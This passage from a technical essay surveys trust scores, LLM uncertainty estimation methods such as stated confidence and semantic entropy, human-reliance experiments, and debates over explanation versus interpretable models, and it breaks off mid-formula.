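People who use a language model through a company's interface usually see only its text. They do not have the training data, and they often cannot see the probabilities the model assigned to its words. A question such as "What is causing this patient's fever?" also has no fixed list of answers, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

The easiest score to obtain is the model's stated confidence. The prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is right, so this method has no equivalent of neighbours or distances. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ConfidenceBench* with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that no model could have trained on them, and asked every model each question three times. Some questions had answers that nobody could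 know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, and its stated confidence was nearly always close to 25% or above 80%.

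ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weakly supported, because its Brier score equals the winner's to three decimal places. The Brier score also mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.16.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, one of the best-known versions, works as follows:

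1. Ask the question several times, with enough randomness in the output for the answers to vary.
2. Use a separate language model to judge, for each pair of answers, whether each implies the other. If so, put them in the same group.
3. Calculate the share $p_k$ of answers in each group, and from these the entropy $U = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$.

Suppose five replies are "flu", "influenza", "it is the flu", "a cold" and "pneumonia". The first three have the same meaning, so the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. The groups replace classes, the model's other answers replace neighbours, and the test of meaning replaces distance.

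Entropy describes the whole set of answers, not the one the doctor receives. If the system showed her "a cold", the entropy would still be 0.95, although only one answer in five supports that diagnosis. The SelfCheckGPT method avoids this problem by measuring how strongly the other answers contradict each sentence of the answer shown.

A second model can also rate the answer. The simplest way is to show it the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain. A program can then convert its reply to 1, 0 or 0.5. Alternatively, the second model answers the question itself, and a program checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. Some systems ask the original model to rate its own answer, which avoids running a second model but provides no independent view.

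*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only the model's text. It used four models (two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini) and sampled 500 questions for each model and dataset. Three of the four datasets required free-text answers, which GPT-5.1 judged against reference answers. The table gives averages over the free-text datasets and the four models for some of the methods.

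| Method | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Stated confidence in several candidate answers, asked once | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy, five answers | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| SelfCheckGPT, five other answers | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Stated confidence, combined over five answers | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Stated confidence in several candidates, combined over five answers | 0.825 | 0.086 |
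| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

SteerConf repeats the question with prompts that push the model towards caution or boldness. It then multiplies the average stated confidence by measures of how stable the answer and the confidence are across these prompts. It had the highest average AUROC, but no method was best for every model and dataset.

Asking for the probabilities of several candidate answers worked about as well as semantic entropy and needed only one request. Asking five times helped more, raising the AUROC of plain stated confidence from 0.722 to 0.808. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence, but combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help. The calibration figures are harder to compare because entropy is not a probability. Wang and Zhang had to convert it into one, and they set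 aside 50 labelled questions for such adjustments.

### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement among a model's answers is not evidence that they are right. If the model outputs "flu" five times for a patient with pneumonia, the entropy of its answers is 0, the same as for five correct answers. Its stated confidence doesn't help if it gives 95% for each wrong answer.

A stricter threshold cannot remove these errors. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 answers, and for 600 of them all five samples agree. Those 600 all have the lowest possible entropy, and if 100 of them are wrong, their error rate is about 17%. The hospital can accept fewer answers, but it cannot use entropy to choose the better ones among the 600.

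More samples help only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it repeats a wrong answer 95% of the time, five samples will all give that answer in 77% of cases, and 20 samples will in 36%. If it repeats the answer 99.9% of the time, 20 samples will all give it in 98% of cases.

Wang and Zhang's figures suggest that such errors are common in weaker models. On HotpotQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, the smaller Qwen3 model answered 26% of the questions correctly. When each question was asked once, the model's calibration error was 0.64, which implies an average stated confidence of about 91% if it was overconfident at every level. Combining five answers halved the calibration error to 0.32, which is still very large. If the model's wrong answers had usually varied between attempts, comparing its answers should have revealed more of the overconfidence.

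Adding more participants does not necessarily solve the problem. In one method that Wang and Zhang tested, several agents (instances of a language model with different roles) propose answers and others discuss them. Its AUROC was 0.787, lower than that of stated confidence combined over five answers. Wang and Zhang suggest that agents with minority answers may adopt the majority's answer even when it is wrong. A separate model can do better if its errors differ, and they cite research in which even a weaker model added useful information, but two models that have learned the same mistake from similar text will agree on it.

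### Which methods use outside evidence?

The 2018 score can be low even when the classifier is confident, because it uses labels that did not come from the classifier. Only some of the adaptations keep this property.

| Method | In place of the nearest labelled example | Labelled evidence from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| NeighborAgg | several labelled examples per class | yes |
| RETRO-VIZ | past cases with known outcomes | yes |
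| TrustVLM | average of labelled images | yes |
| Stated confidence, SteerConf | nothing | no |
| Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT | the model's other answers | no |
| Rating by a second model | the second model's judgement | no, but the judgement is from outside |

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT use a separate model to compare answers, but it only checks whether they agree in meaning and has no information about the patient or the right diagnosis. All the methods without labelled evidence still need some graded answers to choose a sensible threshold, though far fewer than a store of neighbours would require.

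APRICOT, a method that Wang and Zhang describe but did not include in their benchmark, is a closer equivalent of the trust score for language models. It groups similar past questions, calculates how often the language model was right in each group, and trains a second model to predict that rate from the question and the answer. If a language model had been right on only 40% of a hospital's past questions about drug doses, its answer to a new question about doses would receive a low score even if it gave the same answer 20 times. The hospital would first have to grade enough answers to each kind of question, and a group's rate cannot show which answers in the group are wrong.

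## Does a trust score explain a prediction, and does it help the person deciding?

A trust score rates a prediction but does not explain how the model reached it. The labelled examples behind the score can still give a doctor reasons to believe or doubt the prediction. But the score may not improve her decisions. In the experiment closest to this use, showing people a reliability figure for each case affected when they followed the model but did not make their decisions more accurate.

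### Is the score a kind of explanation?

Seldon lists trust scores among the explanation methods in the manual for its Alibi library. This is defensible because the score comes from particular past cases that a doctor can look up. People give each other reasons like "The most similar patient on record had flu, and the closest one without flu was three times as far away." *PCNN* (2023), a study of image classifiers, notes that researchers have traditionally considered nearest-neighbour classifiers explainable by design. A trust score compares the model with such a classifier.

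The library's code puts trust scores in a module named "confidence", and the manual treats explanation as a separate step. A low score that conflicts with the model's own probabilities is a warning, and the user can then explain the prediction with another tool. One option is anchors, which are conditions sufficient for the prediction, such as "temperature above 39 °C and a positive swab". Another is contrastive explanations, which identify what would have to be different for the prediction to change.

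de Bie and colleagues object that the 2018 method does not explain why a prediction is or isn't trustworthy. A score of 0.4 leaves the doctor to guess what is wrong. Their RETRO-VIZ plot of a case beside its neighbours fills this gap, but it explains the score rather than the model. Apart from the effect of filtering out the examples with the largest errors, the plot would look the same for any model that made the same forecast.

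Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023) raise a more general objection in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*. They define trust as a person's subjective confidence, which may vary with experience, whereas a trustworthy system must demonstrate, against some reference, that it is behaving correctly. They cite the 2018 score as evidence that people can trust a system without interpretability, the ability to present something in terms a person understands. But they argue that trustworthiness requires interpretability, because nobody can demonstrate correct behaviour without an explanation that people can follow.

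Their definitions fit the 2018 score poorly. They class it as a measure of trust, but its calculation doesn't involve anyone's confidence. It checks a prediction against the labels of similar cases, used as a reference, which is closer to what they call trustworthiness. They also complain that the calculation, a ratio of two distances, lacks transparency. This is hard to accept when the distances are between patients' measurements, but fair when they come from a hidden layer of a neural network.

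### A right answer for the wrong reason

A single case can test both positions. Suppose a hospital's model predicts pneumonia for everyone on ward 7, because most of the pneumonia patients in its training data were there. The model ignores temperature and blood oxygen. Patient 1 is on ward 7 with a high fever, low oxygen and pneumonia. Patient 2 has healthy lungs and is there only because the other wards were full.

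Suppose the coordinates are standardized temperature, standardized oxygen, and ward, which is 1 for ward 7 and 0 for any other ward. The closest example with pneumonia is at (1.8, −1.9, 1), and the closest without pneumonia is at (0.2, 0.1, 0).

| | Coordinates | Distance to "pneumonia" | Distance to "no pneumonia" | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | (2.0, −2.0, 1) | 0.22 | 2.94 | 13.2 |
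| Patient 2 | (0.1, 0.0, 1) | 2.55 | 1.01 | 0.40 |

Patient 1's prediction gets a very high score, 13.2, although the model used only the ward. A model that used the temperature and oxygen properly would also predict "pneumonia" and get the same score. With these coordinates, the score depends on the model only through the predicted class, so two models that give the same answer for different reasons get the same score.

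The neighbours are good evidence that patient 1 has pneumonia, but they are not the model's reason for predicting it. One side of the dispute uses "explain" to mean giving such evidence, and the other uses it to mean giving the model's reason. De Bie and colleagues similarly distinguish two senses of "trustworthy". In work on explainers, the word usually implies that a prediction rests on factors an expert would accept. Jiang and colleagues use it to mean that the prediction is reasonable given the training data. The prediction for patient 1 is trustworthy only in the second sense.

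Which sense matters depends on who is deciding. A doctor treating patient 1 needs to know whether the diagnosis is right, and the neighbours help her judge that. A hospital deciding whether to keep the model needs to know that it relies on the ward, because this reliance also produces the wrong diagnosis for patient 2. The low score of 0.40 flags that error but doesn't identify its cause. An accurate explainer would assign nearly all the credit to the ward for both patients, which would expose the cause but not show that one of the two diagnoses is correct.

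Measuring distances in a layer of the model makes the score a less independent check, but it can make the neighbours a better explanation of the model. Suppose the layer has kept only the ward. Patient 2's closest matches would then be pneumonia patients who share nothing with him except ward 7, and a doctor who read their records might work out that the model was relying on the ward. But his distance to "pneumonia" would be zero, so his score would be enormous and would not flag the error.

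Ghobrial and colleagues propose to check predictions against a list of features that people have agreed on in advance. In their case study, a neural network finds people in photographs and draws a box around each one. Other networks then look for a face, a palm and legs. The score for a box is

$$TS = \sum_z \beta_z\, a_z\, R_z$$

where $R_z$ is the area of overlap between the box and a detected part $z$, $a_z$ is 1 if the overlap is large enough and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_z$ is a weight. They report that this improved the precision of accepted detections by about 20% over the network's confidence alone.

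A user can follow this check easily. The network reported a person, and the box contains a face and two legs. But a face inside the box does not show that the network used the face. For object detectors, the method takes the whole box as the explanation, so a network that had learned to look for pavements could pass whenever someone was standing on one. Like the trust score, the check gives evidence that the answer is right but does not show why the model gave it. The check's detectors for faces, hands and legs are also neural networks.

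### A model that people can explain but should not trust

Hall and colleagues examined a model of credit-card default for which an explanation is available but trust is missing, the opposite of patient 1's case. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees, and Shapley values showed that it relied heavily on the customer's latest repayment status.

That finding alone is no reason to reject the model. A recent late payment is a sensible sign of trouble, and a loan officer might find the explanation reassuring. The reason to distrust the model came from comparing its predictions with what customers did. It often failed to predict defaults among customers who had recently paid on time, and often failed to predict payment among those who had recently paid late. The Shapley values suggested the likely cause of these errors.

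Hall and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use explanations to understand a model, and use debugging and tests for discrimination to decide whether to trust it. They add that explanations typically raise trust as a side effect when people find them acceptable. The credit model shows the danger in that, since most people would accept its main factor.

A trust score would not necessarily have done better. It might flag a customer who paid late last month if the most similar past customer went on to repay. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues described earlier, the trust score ranked a neural network's errors on credit-card default less well than the network's own confidence did.

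An explanation can also give people the reasons for a decision, which a reliability score cannot. Hall and colleagues point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act require notices to people for many adverse decisions on credit, employment and insurance, and that Shapley values could help lenders rank the reasons in these notices. A lender might recheck a refusal because its trust score is 0.6, but the score gives the customer nothing to dispute. A list of similar customers who defaulted would not help her much either, because the refusal may have been based on something she does not share with them.

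### Other measures called trust scores

Some researchers use similar names for measures of different things. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, measured how people respond to a model. In one experiment, paid online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They never saw the model's predictions, but some saw three highlighted words that an explainer had picked as important to the model. One explainer was LIME. The other, COVAR, ranks words by how strongly they vary with the model's predictions.

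Their trust coefficient compares how closely the workers' answers $H$ match the model's predictions $M$ and the true labels $Y$:

$$\bar{T} = \frac{I(H, M)/t}{I(H, Y)/t}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information one set of labels gives about another, and $t$ is the average time per answer. A value above 1 means the answers follow the model more closely than they follow the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as too much trust.

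| Highlighted words | Trust coefficient | Workers' accuracy | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 78.0% | 8.9 |
| LIME | 0.961 | 81.7% | 7.2 |
| COVAR | 1.215 | 84.5% | 6.7 |

By this measure, the workers who trusted the model too much were also the most accurate. The model was right about 87% of the time, more often than workers who had no help, so relying on it improved their answers on average even though they repeated some of its mistakes.

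The coefficient doesn't reflect how long people take to decide, although Schmidt and Biessmann write that it does. In their definition, the same $t$ appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. The coefficient is also hard to compare between models. With two equally common classes and evenly spread errors, a worker who always copied an 87% accurate model would have a coefficient of 2.26. Copying a 99% accurate model would give only 1.09, because that model's answers nearly match the truth.

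"Trust score" has a third meaning in medicine. In *A Trust-Based Methodology to Evaluate Deep Learning Models for Automatic Diagnosis*, Parra, Ojeda and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network relied on the right part of an image. They used photographs of the retina from patients with ocular toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can damage sight. An ophthalmologist marked the lesions, and an explainer called integrated gradients gave each pixel a number for its contribution to the network's output. An image passed if the pixels inside the lesions had significantly higher numbers than the rest. The trust score is the share of correctly diagnosed images of diseased retinas that passed.

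| Network | Accuracy | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 75% | 0.67 |
| VGG16 | 97% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 94% | 0.14 |

The two accurate networks did much worse on the score than the inaccurate one. They may have relied on some quirk of the photographs, or on real signs of disease outside the marked lesions, and the score does not distinguish between these. The evidence is also limited, because the test set had only 32 images and the score uses only the diseased ones, so a single image can change it by 6 points or more. Parra and colleagues assumed that doctors would trust a network that relies on the same parts of an image as they do, but they did not ask any doctors to use it.

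The ward-7 model makes the differences between the four measures easier to see.

| Measure | What it compares | Would it reveal that the model relied on the ward? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 trust score | an input with labelled examples | no, though it may flag the resulting errors |
| Trustworthiness score | a detected object with a list of expected parts | no |
| Trust coefficient | people's answers with the model's and with the truth | no |
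| Eye-disease trust score | the pixels behind a prediction with a doctor's markings | yes, in an equivalent case with images, if the explainer is accurate |

### What people say and what they do

Whether a trust score helps someone depends on the decisions she makes with it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines overreliance as failing to correct a wrong prediction and underreliance as failing to accept a right one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance, lists these measures separately from people's ratings of how much they trust a system.

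The distinction matters because greater reliance on the model can raise accuracy without improving judgement. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right in 60 cases and the doctor in the other 40. The table shows how many final diagnoses are right depending on how often the doctor switches to the model's answer.

| | Switches when the model is right | Switches when the model is wrong | Right diagnoses |
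|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Score that only persuades | 80% | 80% | 56 |
| Score that informs | 80% | 20% | 80 |

A persuasive score improves the result slightly because the model is better than the doctor, but it would make the result worse if the doctor were better. Researchers who report only overall accuracy, or only how often people agreed with the model, can therefore mistake persuasion for help.

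Stated trust is even weaker evidence. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant saw three kinds of explanation for five patients. Feature attributions listed how much each measurement contributed, counterfactuals showed changes that would lower the predicted risk, and rules gave conditions sufficient for the prediction.

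After each explanation, participants rated how strongly they agreed that it had increased their trust, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. All were significantly above zero, but even the highest was only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". The attributions also showed an average of 5.6 measurements per patient, against 3.8 for the other two kinds, which may explain some of their lead.

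The study did not measure whether participants made correct decisions. The model flagged all five patients as high-risk, and a clinician had confirmed beforehand that they looked high-risk. Participants had no false alarm to reject, so a method would have scored well even if it made people believe every alert. Brown and colleagues did record one change in behaviour. Participants ranked the measurements that mattered most for each patient, and changed 0.68 positions on average after seeing an explanation. It is unknown whether the new rankings were better.

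Asking people how much they trust a tool can give the wrong idea of how much it influences them. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in the diagnostic advice of some AI tools than in the Centor score, a familiar clinical checklist, but were more likely to agree with the AI's advice.

People's confidence is no better a guide to whether an explanation helps them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and then fell slightly to 48.8% with the explanation, but their confidence rose across the stages. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these questions, they would have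 done far better by copying its answers, so their main problem was relying on the AI too little, and the explanations did not fix it. The reported statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Some of that gap may come from the AI failing on harder cases. The clinicians' confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy, so they could not use it to tell when they were more likely to be wrong.

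*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. It lists confidence signals and relevant explanations among the influences. In one of the 11, explanations made clinicians better at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, as a useful trust score should.

### Showing people how reliable each prediction is

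Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran the most direct test of a per-case figure in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. The workers practised on 20 people and then made 40 predictions for small cash rewards. After each prediction, they could keep their own answer or use the model's. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. The model's probabilities were well calibrated, so this figure was accurate.

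Showing workers the model's confidence changed their behaviour in the intended direction. Workers who did not see it switched to the model's answer at about the same rate whether the confidence was high or low. Those who saw it switched much more often when it was above 80%, and showed little difference below that. This happened even when the model's answer was hidden and the workers had to delegate the decision without seeing it.

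Showing workers the model's confidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final decisions. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model found the same cases hard. The workers had usually already reached the same answer when the model was confident, and their own answers were no better than the model's when it was not.

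A hospital could face the same problem. Suppose a model is right for 95 of 100 patients when its confidence is high and for 60 of 100 when it is low, while a doctor is right for 88 and 55 of the same patients. If she follows the model only when its confidence is high, 150 of the 200 diagnoses are right. If she always follows it, 155 are. Low confidence correctly marks the predictions that are more likely to be wrong, but the doctor is even less accurate than the model on those patients. If she had information the model lacks, such as the results of a physical examination, she might be right for 70 of them, and following the model only when its confidence is high would then give 165 correct diagnoses.

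A low trust score is useful only if someone can do better than the model on the cases it flags. The score has a possible advantage here, because it can flag cases in which the model is confident, and a doctor is more likely to know better in those cases. None of the experiments described here showed people a trust score like the 2018 one, so this advantage is untested.

Zhang and colleagues also gave nine workers a chart of Shapley values instead of the confidence figure. How often they switched hardly varied with the model's confidence, and their accuracy did not improve, though an experiment with nine people could have missed a modest benefit. By contrast, explanations improved people's accuracy in an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Zhang and colleagues note that those explanations made people accept predictions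 whether they were right or wrong, like the persuasive score in the table above.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people received an explanation of an AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7, and their reported reliance on the AI was also similar across the three conditions. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, whatever explanation they received.

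A reliability figure can also do harm if it is too high or too low. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people gained less from an AI whose stated confidence was too low than from a well-calibrated one, because they ignored more of its good advice. The trust score can lead to the same mistake, since a doctor who considers any score below 5 weak might dismiss a sound diagnosis with a score of 1.8. A hospital could reduce the risk by converting the score into a success rate, such as "the model was right for 93% of past patients with scores like this one".

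### Showing people the neighbours

The examples behind the score may help where the number doesn't. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly. People who also saw the picture's nearest neighbours in the classifier's feature space made better predictions. This supports the view that neighbours can explain a model, provided the distances are measured in the model's own feature space. But Glasgow and colleagues also found signs that the neighbours swayed people's own judgement of what was in the picture. A doctor swayed in this way would be less able to catch the model's mistakes.

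Which neighbours people see affects how well they judge a prediction. *PCNN* describes a test in which people had to accept or reject a classifier's labels for images from very similar classes, such as species of bird. When they saw neighbours from the predicted class alone, they often accepted wrong answers, because a bird of the wrong species can look much like the one in the picture. Adding the nearest images from the other probable classes improved their accuracy.

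The trust score is well suited to explanation by example, since computing it already requires finding the closest example of the predicted class and the closest example of any other class. A doctor could see both, for instance the most similar flu patient and the most similar patient with a different diagnosis. Showing only the flu patient would hide the comparison that produced the score. However, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on incorrect advice, even though they appeared to make the predictions easier to interpret.

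*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests why results differ so much between experiments. People weigh the effort of using an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves. If both are about equally tiring, they may do neither and accept the AI's answer. The paper argues that earlier experiments mostly tested such cases, and reports evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Comparing two photographs of birds takes seconds, but comparing two patients across dozens of measurements could take as long as making the diagnosis.

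de Bie and colleagues suggest a way to save that effort, which they have not tested. A program would compute the score for every prediction and show the plot of neighbours only when the score fell below a threshold. The doctor could then spend her time on the doubtful cases, but she would never see the neighbours of a wrong prediction that had received a high score.

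## Can one black box audit another?

Suppose a hospital hesitates to rely on its diagnostic model because nobody can follow how the model works. It buys an explainer, which attributes a diagnosis of pneumonia to a fever and low blood oxygen. If the explainer is another neural network, nobody can follow how it arrived at that explanation either. This leads to a paradox:

1. A tool deserves trust only if people can inspect how it works.
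2. People cannot inspect the diagnostic model.
3. People cannot inspect the explainer.
4. The explainer therefore doesn't deserve trust, and its output cannot justify trust in the model.

Using a third tool to check the explainer repeats the problem unless people can inspect that tool. One could reply that trust doesn't require inspection, make the explainer simple enough to inspect, or accept the conclusion and stop using black boxes for important decisions.

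### Trust based on tested behaviour

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) rejects the first premise. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients who receive a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, and gradually learn to rely on the device as it keeps working.

Shen defines trust relative to a contract, which specifies the cases, the task and the standard for success. A hospital's contract might be that the model is right for at least 95% of adult emergency patients. The model's trustworthiness is the probability that it will meet the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. Each piece of evidence pairs a finding with the conclusion it supports. For example, if the model was right for 960 of 1,000 new patients, it is probably right for about 96% of similar patients. An explanation matters only if it implies something about how the model will behave.

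Shen also ranks how much access people can have to a model. At the lowest level, they don't know it exists. At the second, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent. At the third, they can run it at will, and at the highest, they can also see how it works. Shen argues that running a model at will is enough to evaluate trust in it, without inspecting how it works. Shen also considers running complex models necessary, just as programmers test a program even after reading its code.

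The claim that running the model is enough follows almost directly from Shen's definitions, because they define trust as a forecast of the model's behaviour. In practice, a hospital also needs to know the right answers, because it can run the model on a million old records but can count errors only in those with a confirmed diagnosis.

Tests can also miss rare failures. The earlier model predicts pneumonia for everyone on ward 7. If one patient in 1,000 is on that ward with healthy lungs, a test on 1,000 random patients has a 37% chance of including no such patient. Someone who could see that the model used the ward would immediately suspect the problem and test for it. Shen accepts that inspection can require less data than testing, especially for finding a model's weaknesses. One of Shen's examples is an image classifier that recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, so it will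 probably fail on sauce without a spoon.

Tested behaviour can justify trust in an explainer too, but only if someone can check what its output implies. Hospital records can show whether the model's diagnosis was right, but not whether fever was the reason for it. To test that, the hospital can change the temperature in the input, run the model again and see whether the diagnosis changes. The trust score is easier to test because it doesn't give reasons for a prediction. The hospital only has to check whether predictions with low scores are wrong more often.

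### Simple checkers and shared mistakes

The trust score is a ratio of two distances. If these are distances between patients' measurements, a doctor with the two nearest patients' records could recompute the score on a calculator, so the third premise of the paradox is false for this tool. Distances between the network's own activations are harder to inspect and make the score a less independent check.

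Suppose a network has learned to detect pneumonia from temperature and ignores blood oxygen. A new patient has pneumonia without a fever, and the network predicts "no pneumonia". In standardized units, his temperature and oxygen are (0.1, −2.0). The nearest healthy patient is at (0.0, 0.1), and the nearest other patient with pneumonia, who also had little fever, is at (0.4, −1.9). The table compares the trust score computed from these measurements with the score computed from a layer of the network that has kept only the temperature.

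| Coordinates | Distance to "no pneumonia" | Distance to "pneumonia" | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and oxygen | 2.10 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| The network's layer | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

The trust score computed from the original measurements flags the error, but the score computed from the layer supports the wrong prediction, because the layer no longer contains the information that would reveal the error. In general, if a layer turns two inputs into the same activations, both inputs get the same prediction and the same trust score from that layer.

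The labelled examples can also cause shared mistakes. If a hospital's records list early pneumonia as flu, a model trained on them will learn to predict flu for such patients, and their nearest neighbours will have the same wrong label. Using patients whose diagnoses a specialist has confirmed separately will help, but using raw measurements won't. As the earlier arithmetic on disagreements showed, a checker misses the errors it shares with the model, even if the checker is easy to understand.

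Simple surrogates have a different weakness, because people can read one correctly and still draw a false conclusion about the black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives COMPAS as an example. US courts use this commercial tool in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS scores, found that the surrogate depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too.

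Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, apart from race's correlation with age and criminal record. If a tool's scores fall with age in a curve, a straight line fitted to them will leave errors. If the age distribution also differs between racial groups, adding race to the surrogate can reduce those errors. Anyone could inspect ProPublica's model, but inspecting it did not show whether COMPAS worked the same way.

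### Using an interpretable model from the start

Rudin accepts the paradox's conclusion and proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people in the field can understand, such as a short list of rules. It needs no separate explainer, so there is one model to check for faults instead of two.

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", where an explanation is a second model that imitates the black box. If it imitated the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

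This argument doesn't apply to explanations that cover only part of a model's behavior. For example, "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a lender's model without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin objects that these counterfactual explanations are rarely enough for important decisions, partly because they don't show how to account for facts outside the database. The step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box is also weak, because it assumes that trust requires inspection, which Shen denies. An electrocardiogram machine, for example, can be accurate even if a published explanation of how it works is wrong.

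A stronger part of Rudin's case is that the black box is often unnecessary. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS:

1. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.

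For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimizing

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. COMPAS requires more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake. A judge can check the three rules against a person's record in seconds.

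Rudin argues that this result is typical of tables with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

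The same reasoning applies to the nearest-neighbour classifier behind the trust score. If it is as accurate as the model, the hospital could use it instead, and each diagnosis would come with the past case it was based on.

Interpretable models have drawbacks. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute. Experts must also decide what counts as interpretable in their field, and companies may earn less from a model that anyone can copy. Shen adds that transparent models have not matched the best black boxes in many important applications, and that a black box is more trustworthy than a transparent model if it clearly meets a contract better. Shen also cites experiments in which people were worse at correcting the mistakes of transparent models, perhaps because seeming to understand the model gave them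 a false sense of security.

Rudin's solution also doesn't remove the need for testing. The three rules show exactly why the model predicts an arrest, but only data can show how often it is right. Rudin concedes that imperfect explanations can help. In one study, a network for reading X-rays relied on the word "portable", which appeared in the image when staff used a mobile machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed this. So an explanation can help find faults even if it isn't reliable enough to justify trust.

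### How much data an auditor needs to check explanations

Suppose a company uses a black box to screen job applications and gives every applicant a decision and an explanation. A regulator collects many of these pairs to check whether the explanations match the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many pairs she needs.

They treat an explanation for a person $x$ as a region $R_x$ around that person and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the black box $f$ inside it. For example, the explanation might be that the model accepts everyone with a degree and three to five years of experience. Its local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the black box disagree:

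$$L(x) = \Pr\big(g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big)$$

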